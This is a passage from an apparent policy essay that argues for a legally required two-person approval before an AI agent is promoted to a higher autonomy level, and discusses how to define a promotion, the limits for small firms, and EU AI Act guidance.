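A two-person rule would also take little staff time. At the payments company, it would use up about 3% of the time that a promotion saves. A legal duty would help an approver whose manager wants the promotion by Friday, because "the law doesn't allow it" is easier to say than "I'm not convinced". Voluntary rules are easier to ignore, as the reported bypassing of Amazon's two-person rule suggests.

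The hardest part of writing a law that requires two signatures to promote an agent to a higher autonomy level is defining a promotion. Under a broad definition, a programmer would need two signatures to tell Claude Code not to ask again about a type of command, which would be absurd. A law that referred to named levels would be too easy to evade, since a company could keep a level's name and change its definition. Small firms may not have a second person who understands the agent. People may also sign without checking anything, which would leave the company with a false sense of safety and records that look compliant to the regulator.

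These objections are stronger against a general law than a narrow one. A reasonable rule would cover only high-risk systems, and only changes that remove a person's prior approval of decisions that seriously affect others. A second person who did not propose the change would have to agree to it, and it would be recorded in a log entry that neither of them could edit. The AI Act already requires two people to verify a face match, so lawmakers have accepted the principle for a single decision, and raising an agent's autonomy level can affect thousands of decisions.

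The Commission could achieve part of this without a new law. It could state in its guidelines that switching off an approval step the conformity assessment relied on is a substantial modification, and that a deployer's "appropriate" measures include limiting who can switch it off. Neither change would help the payments company's suppliers, because the agent that edits their bank details would still not be classed as high-risk.
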